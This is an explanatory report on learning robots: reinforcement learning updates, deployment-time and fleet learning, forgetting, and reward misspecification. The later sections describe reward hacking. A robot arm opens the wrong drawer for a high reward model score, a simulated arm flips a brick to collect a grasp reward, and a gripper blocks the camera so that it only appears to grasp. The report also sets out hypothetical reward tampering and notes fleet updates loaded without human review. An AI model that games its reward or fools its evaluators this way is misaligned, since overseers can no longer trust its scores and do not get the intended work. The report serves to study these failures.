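# Can robots that learn change their own behaviour beyond what their designers intended?

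## What a learning robot consists of, and what "beyond design intent" can mean

A learning robot is a machine whose behaviour comes at least partly from training. Its designers choose its body, the tasks it practises and how to score each attempt, and they write the software that turns attempts into adjustments. Some robots finish learning before they start work, while others keep adjusting on the job, using their own attempts and people's corrections. Either way, training is meant to produce behaviour, including individual movements, that no programmer specified, which raises the question of how far that behaviour can depart from what the designers intended.

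Design intent means what the designers wanted the robot to do and the limits they wanted it to stay within, whether or not the training score reflects them. Whether a robot can go beyond that intent depends on which part of the robot is being considered, because training changes some parts constantly and others not at all.

### One arm and one drawer

A robot arm in front of a small chest might be told to open the middle drawer. Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a real arm, a Franka Research 3, on a similar task. It had to open the correct drawer by its small handle and received no reward for opening a wrong one.

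The arm senses the scene through cameras and its own posture through sensors in its joints. The images and joint readings go to the policy, the trained function that turns them into the robot's next action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a very long list of numbers called weights. For each set of inputs, it outputs a small movement of the gripper, such as a little forward with a slight turn.

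The policy acts on the motors indirectly, through a motor controller that converts each requested movement into commands for the joints and keeps the body stable. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) puts the speed of this layer at roughly 50 to 1,000 cycles a second, against about 5 to 200 for the skills above it in some commercial robots. The controller also rescales, delays and weakens the requested movements, enough that Asayesh and colleagues fitted a small extra model to predict what motion a command would actually produce.

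The reward is the number that training tries to increase, and it stands in for what the designers want. An obvious choice here is 1 if the drawer is open at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise. In simulation, the program can calculate this from the drawer's position. On a real robot, a person, a hand-written check or a reward model has to judge every attempt, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. A reward model is a trained network that produces the reward, for instance by scoring how well camera images match the instruction, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other trained network.

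The training procedure is the code around all of this. It collects attempts, stores them with their rewards, adjusts the weights and starts again. Training on a physical robot also requires resets. Someone or something must shut the drawer before the next attempt, and an arm that strays must return to a usable position. Asayesh and colleagues defined a safety box around the task and counted a violation whenever the arm left the box or the controller failed.

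The last part of the system is the people who design the procedure and decide whether a newly trained version replaces the old one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, reports that most systems still depend on people for both tasks.

### Where the behaviour comes from

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical score, and the training code then adjusts the system to make higher-scoring actions more likely. A robot arm can learn to open a drawer this way without being shown how to pull. Most of its early attempts fail, but the ones that open the drawer shape the next version of its policy.

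In imitation learning, a person typically demonstrates the task by steering the arm by remote control, and training fits the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. The policy therefore picks up the demonstrator's awkward habits along with the useful ones. If it drifts into a situation that no demonstration covers, it may have no good action to take. Asayesh and colleagues compared imitation alone with imitation followed by practice with rewards on a harder task, in which the arm had to insert an object into a slot on a turning disk. Their 50 demonstrations contained only stationary disks. With the disk turning, the imitation policy succeeded 10% of the time, and the policy that had also practised with rewards succeeded 90% of the time. These percentages are imprecise because each method had only two training runs. Still, nobody had demonstrated how to follow a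 moving slot, so that part of the skill came from practice.

Practice on a physical robot takes time, wears out parts and requires supervision. Much training therefore happens in a physics simulation, where many virtual arms can fail in parallel without damaging hardware. Engineers then transfer the finished policy to the real robot. Simulators omit some physical effects, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on the robot. Grid Robotics reports that simulation-trained policies have achieved agile walking and versatile whole-body control of humanoids, but remain specialised to particular tasks and bodies.

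A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Because the instruction is part of the input, the same weights can attempt many tasks, such as "open the middle drawer" and "put the cup in the sink". Engineers can combine these methods freely. For example, they may take a vision-language-action model, train it on demonstrations of the drawer task, improve it by reinforcement learning in simulation, and only then load it onto a robot arm.

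### What training alters and what it leaves alone

Training usually changes the policy's weights but not the training process itself. According to Luo and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning usually changes the policy and the value function, which helps training by predicting how much reward is still to come, and usually leaves the reward and the learning algorithm fixed. In *CriticHack*, for example, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on a simulated chest of drawers. Training could adjust all 251.7 million weights of the network that generates the arm's movements, over 40 rounds of 126 attempts each, while the reward model, a network called Robometer, stayed frozen throughout.

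The reward stays fixed because a policy of this kind outputs movements and has no access to the reward code. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, note that grasping more reliably does not give a policy an interface for editing a training script. Somebody has to build that interface, and some research groups now do, usually by putting a language model that writes programs in charge of the training code.

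Limits on force and speed normally sit outside the policy as well. Grid Robotics calls for the layers below the decision-making model to enforce these limits and protective stops, so that safety never depends on the model's judgement alone. A robot built this way can learn to open drawers badly, but it still cannot pull harder than the limit allows.

This division is only approximate. On humanoids the motor layer is increasingly a large trained network, so part of what looks like fixed machinery is learned. Some systems also refit the reward model on fresh attempts while the policy trains. Zhou and colleagues do not count this as a change in how the robot improves, provided that the refitting follows a fixed recipe. That seems right as a classification, but refitting still changes the scores that shape the policy, and the designers may not have checked the new scoring.

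A robot's behaviour can change even when the weights of its main network are frozen. In a second version of the *CriticHack* training, Luo and colleagues trained only a small selector, which steered the arm by picking one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the frozen network to turn into movements. Other robots store notes, programs and skills outside any network. Grid Robotics cites work in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, learned manipulation skills on a real arm by tracing each failure to the step that caused it, without demonstrations or changes to its weights.

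### Five meanings of the question

In its mildest sense, "beyond what the designers intended" means unforeseen behaviour that nobody minds. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for vision-language-action models, describes a real robot arm that had to close a drawer. The version trained on demonstrations had copied a human habit of rotating before the push, and it sometimes barely moved. After reinforcement learning in simulation, the arm pushed the drawer shut directly, a shortcut no one had asked for. Both versions succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, but they differed in how they moved and how long they took.

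In reward hacking, the robot earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. In *CriticHack*, a robot arm told to open the middle drawer sometimes opened the upper one, and Robometer could score that attempt as highly as a correct one. Training against such a score made the mistake more common, because the learning process worked as designed but the score it was increasing was faulty.

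Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing something other than the intended goal in new surroundings, even though the reward in training was correct. Suppose a robot arm is trained to open the middle drawer, which always has a red handle during training. A policy that reaches for red handles would earn the same rewards as one that reaches for middle drawers. In a kitchen where the bottom drawer has the red handle, the arm may smoothly open that one instead. This differs from plain incompetence, in which the arm misses the handle or jams the drawer.

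In process revision, by contrast, the system itself changes how it learns, and that change governs its later learning. For example, the robot's software might detect that drawers slide shut again after a success, rewrite the reward code to require that the drawer stay open for three seconds, and train the next policy on the new code. The designers may welcome that change, but they would be less pleased if the software edited the success check to return 1 with the drawer closed. That would be reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task it scores. Ordinary practice does not become process revision, however long it continues. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that practises grasping under a fixed penalty for slips. Further rounds improve the grasp, but no number of them revises the penalty.

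The most ambitious meaning is open-ended self-improvement, in which a robot keeps gaining new capabilities, and better ways of acquiring them, without a fixed end point or human direction. The arm that learned to open drawers would set itself the task of opening cupboards, then working latches, then repairing a broken runner, and it would get better at choosing and organising its practice.

Whether a robot modifies itself is a separate question from whether it acts as its designers intended. A team that builds a robot to rewrite its own reward code intends the rewriting, even if it cannot predict the result. A robot with no access to its own code can still act against its designers' wishes, for example by reaching for the wrong drawer, so preventing self-modification does not guarantee that a robot will behave as intended.

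### Learner and improver

Han and colleagues give this distinction a compact form. They divide the system into a learner, written x, and an improver, written φ (the Greek letter phi). The learner is the part that acts and gets better: the policy, predictive models, stored skills. The improver is the procedure that makes it better: the choice of practice, the reward, the training code, the rule for accepting updates. Two equations describe one round of learning, numbered t:

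x(t+1) = U(x(t), D(t)), where the improver φ(t) determines the update U

φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

D(t) is the experience available in that round, such as a day of drawer attempts with their camera images and outcomes. In the equation for x, the current improver's update produces the next learner from the current learner and that experience. In the equation for φ, a revision operation, R, produces the next improver from the current improver, the current learner and the same experience.

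For most robots that learn, φ stays the same from one round to the next, φ(t+1) = φ(t), until an engineer changes it. Han and colleagues call this fixed-process learning. A robot that learns this way can still go beyond design intent. The direct push on the drawer, the wrong drawer that scored well and the preference for red handles can all arise while φ stays as its designers left it. Process revision requires that the revision operation R change φ and that the new φ govern the next update of x. R itself may stay fixed. For example, a language model that rewrites reward code between training rounds changes φ even if nobody changes the language model or its instructions.

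The symbols refer to what a component does, not where it sits in the robot's memory. A model that predicts how drawers slide is part of the learner when the robot uses it to plan a pull, and part of the improver when it generates imagined attempts for training. Han and colleagues conclude that knowing whether weights, memory or code changed is not enough to identify the kind of change. That also depends on what the edited component does next.

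Research groups use the word "improver" differently. Luo and colleagues describe three layers: a learner, a learning procedure that trains it, and an improver that revises the procedure. Much of what Han and colleagues call the improver is the learning procedure in this account. The improver in the three-layer version may also be a person, as it usually is in a robotics laboratory.

### Four levels of evidence

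Neither equation guarantees improvement. A revised improver can be worse than the one it replaced, and a system can revise itself repeatedly to no effect. Han and colleagues therefore propose four levels, L0 to L3, each with the minimum evidence needed to claim it. The drawer examples below are illustrations.

| Level | Claim | Minimum evidence | Drawer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Task-local adaptation | Feedback changes the current attempt; the change disappears at the next reset | The gripper slips, and the arm tightens its hold for the rest of that attempt |
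| L1 | Persistent capability gain | Experience leaves a lasting capability that benefits later, independent attempts | After a week of practice, the arm opens drawers more reliably from a fresh start |
| L2 | Inherited process revision | The system's own revision of its improver persists and governs later updates | The system changes its rule for choosing which failures to practise, and trains the next policy under the new rule |
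| L3 | Verified improver gain | From the same starting learner, with matched resources and independent tests, the revised improver yields larger gains | With equal robot time, the new rule trains a better policy than the old one |

The step from L2 to L3 is the most demanding because it requires a controlled comparison of two ways of learning as well as a before-and-after score for one robot. The levels grade the evidence for a particular claim about a particular system, not the sophistication of the machine. The amount of human help is recorded separately.

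This scale is one group's proposal in a preprint. Zhou and colleagues published a competing scale, from L0 to L5, in the same month. They distinguish L1 to L4 by whether a change reaches the system that performs tasks or the procedure that improves that system, and by whether the gain holds on one task or several. L5 requires independent evidence that successive revisions keep making improvement more effective, and none of the work they surveyed provides it. The same label can mean different things on the two scales. A robot that gains lasting skill from human corrections can qualify for L1 under Han and colleagues' criteria, but Zhou and colleagues put it at L0 because people intervened. An inherited revision that brings no benefit can count as L2 on Han and colleagues' scale but not on Zhou and colleagues', which requires a gain.

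Both scales measure improvement, and a robot can improve while departing from design intent. In *CriticHack*, the policy that Luo and colleagues trained against Robometer opened the requested drawer more often after training, which is the kind of gain L1 describes, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. Conversely, a system that does exactly what its designers built it to do could produce an L3 result.

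## How reinforcement learning changes a robot's behaviour, before and after deployment

Reinforcement learning changes a robot's behaviour by changing how likely it is to make each movement. For any set of camera images and joint readings, the robot's policy gives each possible movement a probability, and during training the robot picks its next movement at random according to those probabilities. Training then raises the probability of movements that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. The calculation is the same in a simulator, a laboratory or a shop where the robot is already working.

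### One update of the policy

Suppose a gripper can lift a mug by the handle or by the rim, and its policy gives each grasp a probability of 50%. On this attempt, the robot randomly picks the handle and lifts the mug, so the reward is 1. Attempts from this position have succeeded about half the time, so the expected reward was 0.5. The difference, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the policy usually does in the same situation.

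The training code then adjusts the policy with the policy-gradient rule:

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇θ log π(a | s), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The weights move in that direction if the advantage A is positive, which makes the action more likely, and in the opposite direction if A is negative. The step size α scales every move.

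The simplest policy for the mug has a single weight, h, and gives the handle grasp a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), which is 50% when h = 0. For this policy the gradient equals 1 minus the current probability, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, the new weight is 0 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability rises to about 56%. If the mug had slipped, the reward would have been 0 and the advantage −0.5, and the probability would have fallen to about 44%. The exact figures depend on how the policy represents the choice between grasps. With a separate weight for each grasp, the same success would raise the probability of the handle grasp to about 62%.

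The reward is only an input to this calculation. It helps determine A, which determines how far the weights θ move, and the rule changes only those weights. In Han and colleagues' notation, the update changes the learner x but not the improver φ. A robot can still affect its scores, but only through what it does in front of the camera used to score it.

### From one grasp to a whole task

Real tasks involve many choices. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the company Physical Intelligence on tasks that take 5 to 15 minutes, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. The robot's arms receive 50 commands a second, but a person judges the result only at the end. The training code has to work out which of those thousands of movements helped.

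The system uses a value function, a network that predicts future reward, so that early movements can receive credit or blame long before the attempt ends. The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 on success and a large negative number on failure, so during a successful attempt the value function in effect predicts how many steps remain. The advantage of a stretch of movement is the reward collected during it, plus the predicted value at its end, minus the predicted value at its start. Suppose the network predicts 200 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the robot got 30 steps further ahead than expected. If the robot instead drops a cup and the prediction is still 200 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50.

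These estimates are least reliable for actions that the robot has rarely taken, so a large update can make the policy worse. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, limit each update with a widely used variant of the rule called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It maximises the smaller of two quantities:

r · A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A

The ratio r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, raising the probability of the handle grasp from 50% to 60% would improve the objective, but raising it further would not improve it more until the robot's current policy was updated. The policy in *RL-100* generates each movement by refining random noise in several steps, and the training code applies the same advantage to every step.

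Clipping alone was not enough when Lei and colleagues made many updates from the same stored attempts. They warn that performance can crash because repeated updates can push the policy towards actions that the stored data barely covers, where the value estimates are wrong. They therefore also required a learned model of the robot and its surroundings to predict an improvement of at least 5% before a candidate policy could replace the current one.

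The policy-gradient rule needs the probability of each movement, which is hard to calculate for many large vision-language-action models because of how they generate movements. RECAP, the training method that Amin and colleagues developed, shifts probability towards better actions without this calculation. It labels each stored action according to its advantage, adding the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. The model learns to reproduce both good and bad actions with their labels. When the robot works, its software always supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of movement that did better than expected. On the same laundry data, RECAP gave higher throughput than a PPO version, which the team could keep stable only by restricting each change to the model very tightly.

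### Why most robots stop learning when they start work

Most robots with learned policies run with frozen weights. Engineers test the policy after training, and its weights don't change until someone installs a new version. Freezing the weights makes the test meaningful, because the robot goes to work with the same policy that passed. Further training could also make the policy worse. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the only way to find out whether a newly trained version performs worse than the one in service is to have it attempt real tasks.

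Training also needs people to judge attempts and reset the scene, and workplaces rarely provide them. It takes a lot of computing too. One round of RECAP averaged roughly 200 hours on a high-end H100 graphics processor, and took up to 520 hours.

*RL-100* shows how much reinforcement learning can do before a robot's weights are frozen. Lei and colleagues trained separate policies for eight manipulation tasks, including towel folding, pouring, unscrewing and a small bowling game. Training began with 12.5 hours of human demonstrations. The robots then made about 45 hours of attempts, which were stored and used for the gated updates. In a final stage, they made about 40 more hours of attempts, and training used fresh data from the current policy. For seven of the tasks, a person pressed a key to award 1 point for a success, and the software subtracted small penalties for slow or jerky movement.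 For the eighth, pushing a T-shaped block into position, a formula calculated the reward.

Average success rose from 67.8% for the better of two imitation methods to 91.8% after the updates from stored data, and to 100% after the final stage. Across two versions of the final policies, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts. But most tasks had only 50 attempts per version, and a policy that succeeds 50 times out of 50 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The training also changed how the robots moved. Folding a box took 832 control steps on average, compared with 1,266 for a policy trained only by imitation. In the block-pushing task, the robot completed 20 successful trials in the time the expert who recorded the demonstrations needed for 17.

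The team then put the orange-juicing robot in a shopping mall, where it served customers for about seven hours without failure or retraining. Its weights did not change while it was there.

A policy with frozen weights can still respond to what happens during a task, because its inputs change many times a second and a different image leads to a different movement. When someone drags a towel out of position, the next image shows its new location and the policy reaches there. Lei and colleagues pulled at towels, dragged the T-shaped block, and twisted a nut against the robot's hand for up to four seconds. The frozen policies succeeded in 96% of these disturbed trials on average. Policies trained to pour only nuts also poured water successfully in 90% of trials. Such adjustments end with the attempt, which makes them L0 on Han and colleagues' scale.

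A robot's adaptations can last longer if its software keeps notes outside the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested a system in which a language model plans each task, calls the frozen policy or scripted motions as needed, and records what worked. If the policy keeps failing to grasp a red block, for example, the language model may write a note to use a scripted grasp next time. Such notes change what the robot does from one day to the next, but they cannot make the policy better at grasping.

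### Robots that keep learning from their work

Several research groups now update the policy using robots' attempts at the tasks they will be used for. The term "learning from deployment" covers very different arrangements, and people do more of the work in some than in others.

RECAP updates a robot's policy in rounds, not while the robot is working. In each round, the robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. An expert may also take over by remote control to correct a mistake. The team then retrains the value function and the entire vision-language-action model on all the data collected for that task, and uses the retrained model to collect the next batch.

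Amin and colleagues compared a robot model trained by reinforcement learning with the same model after ordinary training on demonstrations, testing both in the setting where the reinforcement learning data was collected. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, reinforcement learning more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours, and another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, raised success to 97%. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove a specific fault when the scoring rules count it as a failure.

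More training did not always improve performance straight away. In box assembly, the number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round of training, then rose to about twice the starting rate by the end of the second.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company AgiBot shortened the training cycle from rounds to minutes. Sixteen two-armed robots worked on eight tasks, four restocking groceries and four longer jobs such as brewing tea and packing shoes. Each robot uploaded its completed attempts to a central computer, which trained one policy for the whole fleet. Every 50 training steps, the computer sent the latest policy back to the robots. Half of these deliveries arrived within 38 seconds, and each robot loaded the new weights between attempts. Wang and colleagues describe no test or human approval before the robots loaded them.

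In AGIBOT's project, a robot received 1 point for a success and 0 for anything else, but the paper does not specify who assigned the labels during training or who reset the scenes. People could take over when they judged that a robot needed correction, and their movements became part of the same training data. The company's own summary of the project, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), presents the wide range of data as the main advantage, because the updates use failed attempts, partial progress and recoveries as well as the successes that imitation would keep.

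This stage of training changed only part of the policy, the smaller network that generates movements. The network that processes images and instructions stayed fixed. The success rate for restocking a freezer, which includes opening its door, rose from 92% to 97%. The fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of data across all eight tasks, only some of it from the freezer task. Other methods already scored 92% to 94% on that task, which left little room for improvement. The longer jobs provide stronger evidence because their average score, which includes partial credit for completed steps, rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

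*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to 96 robots, with operators labelling each outcome and resetting each scene. Its method imitates the fleet's own successes and uses the failures to choose which successes to emphasise. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended, finds the most similar stretches in the fleet's successful attempts, and trains more often on what the robots did there. A failed grasp on one robot can thus lead to more training on a successful grasp by another.

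With this method, success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Each policy ran 120 trials, split between two robots, so successes rose from 95 to 118. Neither robot had contributed training data, so this is good evidence that the skill carries over between machines of the same design. It is weaker evidence about new tasks, because the test used the task practised in training.

ROBO-COP, the system that Zhang and colleagues built around the note-keeping language model, leaves the most decisions to software. After each attempt, one model reads the program and its logs to identify the separate skills, such as picking up a cup, and another checks video frames to see whether each skill succeeded. Only skills that pass both checks become training examples, even if the attempt later failed. A language model then decides whether there is enough useful data to justify training. The policy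 learns by imitating the robot's own successes, which is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

A newly trained candidate does not enter service automatically. For a set number of attempts, the robot tries the candidate on the skills it was meant to improve and falls back on the old policy or scripted motions if it fails. The software adopts the candidate only if it meets three conditions:

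- The overall success rate must not fall more than a set margin below that of the current system.
- Skills gained in earlier updates must not get worse by more than a set margin, where there are enough attempts to compare.
- A language model that reviews the individual attempts must find that the target skills work as intended.

Across ten simulated tasks, ROBO-COP reached 73.8% success from new starting positions, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a frozen policy. A version that trained every 30 attempts and installed every new policy without checking it reached only 65.8%. ROBO-COP's checks rejected 5 of 12 candidate policies. ROBO-COP rejected its first candidate on four tasks, and on three of those the version without checks did worse than the frozen policy. This is the clearest evidence here that choosing which policies to install can matter as much as training them.

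The physical tests were smaller, with 20 trials per task for each system. On one of three tasks, an adopted update raised the number of successes from 7 to 14. On another, the software rejected the candidate update, and performance stayed level with the frozen system. On the third, the controller never triggered training. When the researchers forced an update anyway and installed it without checks, the robot succeeded 4 times instead of 8. This supports the controller's decision to wait, but so few trials can't prove it was right.

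ROBO-COP's choices about training follow procedures its designers wrote. Neither those procedures nor the models that judged the attempts changed as it learned. Under Han and colleagues' definitions, deciding when to apply an update is not by itself process revision.

| System | What the updates change | Who supplies the score | Who resets the scene | Who releases a new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
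| *RL-100* (Lei and colleagues) | The policy, before deployment only | A person with a key; a formula for one task | People | Software accepts or rejects updates from stored data; the team deploys the final policy |
| RECAP (Amin and colleagues) | The whole policy and the value function | People | People | The team, between rounds |
| Learning while Deploying (Wang and colleagues) | The part of the policy that generates movements, and the networks that estimate value | Success or failure labels; labeller not specified | Not specified | Software, every 50 training steps |
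| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | The shared policy | Operators | Operators | Updated policies return to the fleet during training |
| ROBO-COP (Zhang and colleagues) | The policy and the language model's notes | Language and video models | People, outside simulation | Software, after trial use |

None of these systems' updates change the reward or the standard of success. The systems differ in how many versions of the policy can reach the robots before a person looks at one. With RECAP, people handle the data between each version and the next. With Learning while Deploying, a robot may start the afternoon with weights that nobody has tested. Whether its maker may release such a version without a new assessment depends partly on the law.

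### Behaviour that practice does not reach

Policy-gradient learning can only reinforce what the robot tries. Suppose the robot could also lift the mug by hooking a finger inside it, and the policy gives that grasp a probability of 1 in 10,000. In 600 attempts, the size of one RECAP round in the T-shirt test, the robot would have about a 6% chance of trying it even once. Until it does, the grasp gets no score, however well it would have worked. Its probability may still rise or fall as a side effect of updates to similar grasps, because they all depend on the same weights.

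The target that Wang and colleagues set for their policy makes the same limit explicit:

π*(a | s) ∝ πβ(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

The improved policy π* starts from πβ, a fixed policy trained on human demonstrations, and multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with Q, the estimated score for that action. λ controls how strongly Q affects the result. An action with zero probability under πβ still has zero probability under π*. Wang and colleagues set λ to 2, and estimated scores run from about 0 to 1, so the formula can raise the odds of the best action over the worst by a factor of at most about 1.65. A tea-making attempt involves hundreds of such decisions, so these small changes can add up to a large gain in success.

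Designers deliberately limit how much a robot explores, since a robot that tried random movements could break things. As a result, most exploration comes from people or from chance. RECAP, according to Amin and colleagues, relies on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to discover new solutions. Zhang and colleagues report a similar limit for ROBO-COP, which can learn only skills that its policy or scripted tools can already perform at least in part.

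This limit gives some reassurance that a robot will stay within its designers' intent. A robot that learns to fold towels by these methods is very unlikely to acquire an unrelated and elaborate skill that its policy never begins to perform. The limit is less reassuring for a large pretrained model, because its designers may not know everything it can already do with some small probability. Many small steps can also lead far from the starting point if each new policy becomes the reference for the next. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping πβ fixed throughout, whereas the clipped updates in *RL-100* compare each new policy with the last accepted one.

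### Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. An update that improves one skill can therefore damage another, and if the training data no longer includes the older skill, nothing corrects the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A robot that spent a month restocking freezers could become worse at restocking flat shelves, even if it never received a low score for that task.

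The groups that train vision-language-action models design their training to limit this risk. Amin and colleagues keep all the data but restart each round from the original pretrained model, because they found that this avoided drift over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues also retrain from the original model each time, but a new candidate might fail to relearn a skill that an earlier one had, so ROBO-COP checks for regressions. Wang and colleagues mix old and new data in roughly equal parts and freeze the image and language network. Lei and colleagues, whose policies are smaller, periodically retrain by imitation on the whole growing dataset so that reinforcement learning does not erase the skills learned from people.

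The published results still contain signs of skills getting worse. Wang and colleagues compared their method with a version that used a simpler value estimate. As that version learned on the fleet, its average score over the eight tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.88, but its success at restocking the freezer fell from 100% to 92%. In ROBO-COP's simulated tests, the frozen system reached 89.3% on the three tasks the original policy could already do alone, while the learning system reached 80.0%, even with its checks. Either gap may be partly due to chance or to differences in the attempts each system learned from. But the results show why an average is a poor guide to whether a robot has kept every skill.

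Long training can also make a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained standard networks on long sequences of image-recognition and reinforcement-learning tasks. The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, and eventually did no better than a much simpler, shallow network. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random values preserved the ability to learn.

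It is unclear how far this applies to today's large pretrained robot models. The experiments with them have been short by comparison. Wang and colleagues ran fleet learning for four hours, the repeated tests of RECAP covered two rounds, and ROBO-COP used 100 attempts per simulated task. Restarting from the pretrained model also prevents wear from building up, but it requires retraining on an ever larger store of data. A fleet that updated the same weights every few minutes for years would be a much harder test.

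### How behaviour can drift when the reward is correct

These mechanisms can move a robot away from its designers' intentions even if every score is accurate. Suppose both grasps in the mug example always succeed, so the reward is always 1, but the value estimate is still 0.5. Whichever grasp the robot tries first becomes more likely to be tried again. If the robot picks the handle three times in a row, the probability of that grasp rises from 50% to 56%, then to 62%, then to 66%. There is about a 35% chance that the first three attempts will all use the same grasp. Once the value estimate reaches 1, the advantage falls to zero and learning stops, but the robot keeps a preference that its designers did not choose.

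A reward can accurately measure whether a robot restocks a shelf and still leave out something the designers cared about. Suppose the robot can reach the shelf equally well by two paths, one of which passes close to where customers stand. If the reward counts only whether the product ends up on the shelf, training won't favour the safer path, and the robot may learn either one by chance.

Learning from the robot's own work can strengthen such a habit. A policy that usually reaches from the left mostly produces examples of reaching from the left, which the next version learns from. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a store that keeps only the most recent successes, so older ways of doing a task can drop out. The method directs attention to failures, which should help when a habit causes them, but it has no comparable signal for a habit that completes the task in an undesirable way.

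A robot that keeps learning may also forget safe behaviour. For example, it may have learned to slow down when a person reaches into its workspace, and then spend weeks in a closed stockroom where nobody does. Updates that make it faster at stacking boxes could weaken the slowing response, and this would not show up in its stockroom scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method does not explicitly model safety during operation, so something else would have to protect against this kind of change.

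When a fleet of robots shares one policy, an odd habit in the shared weights affects every robot that loads them, not just one machine. Checks before release can catch some of these habits if they test the behaviour that changed. ROBO-COP compares overall success and a list of skills from earlier updates, so a candidate policy that completed its tasks but passed closer to people could meet both conditions.

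## When the reward pays for the wrong behaviour

A robot's chance habits have no particular direction, and later training may undo them. An error in the reward is more systematic because it can push the policy in the same direction in every round of training. This is how reward hacking arises, and recent experiments have measured it closely enough to predict some cases before training starts.

### Why a reward is only a proxy

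Training can only increase something measurable, such as how far a simulated drawer has moved, whether or not the designers get what they wanted. Designers often widen the gap between what they reward and what they want by rewarding intermediate steps, and they may have little choice. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else, the arm never learned the full task, because its early random movements were very unlikely to produce a stack. The team therefore added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table.

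While the team was designing these rewards, one version measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick. Under another version, the arm didn't stack at all, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward. After the team corrected the rewards, trained policies completed the stack from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

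Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward formula with human judgement. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on its scores. With 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to capture in a formula.

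The method worked less well in tests where every comparison came from the start of training. In these tests, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons instead of people. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips didn't cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains. Human judges can also be fooled. In a blog post about the same project, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

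Errors in the reward matter more as optimisation gets stronger. An attempt's score reflects its quality plus some error, so choosing the highest-scoring attempts partly means choosing those whose scores the error inflated most. A scoring mistake that affects one attempt in a thousand barely changes an untrained policy's average score, but if training makes that kind of attempt routine, the mistake can account for most of the trained policy's score.

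### Reward models that judge from camera images

Many research groups score attempts on real robots with vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text. The models compare camera footage with a written instruction. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey these reward models in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. Some estimate the probability of success, some score progress, and others compare two attempts. Other methods have a language model write the reward as code, which is reliable only if the code captures the intended task.

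The survey also warns that a reward may improve a policy without tracking progress accurately, and that an accurate progress estimator may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. Part of the difficulty is that a single image may not show enough to tell how far the task has progressed. A cup on a table looks the same whether the robot has yet to move it or has just put it back.

In the simplest failures, the reward model signals success too early. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm on an assembly task with a nut, using only a vision-language model's output as the reward. The model often signalled success before the arm had finished, sometimes while it was still picking up the nut. During training the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. The team corrects this by rewriting the instruction given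 to the reward model until it stops producing false successes on a few recorded demonstrations. This improved learning in simulation and worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot.

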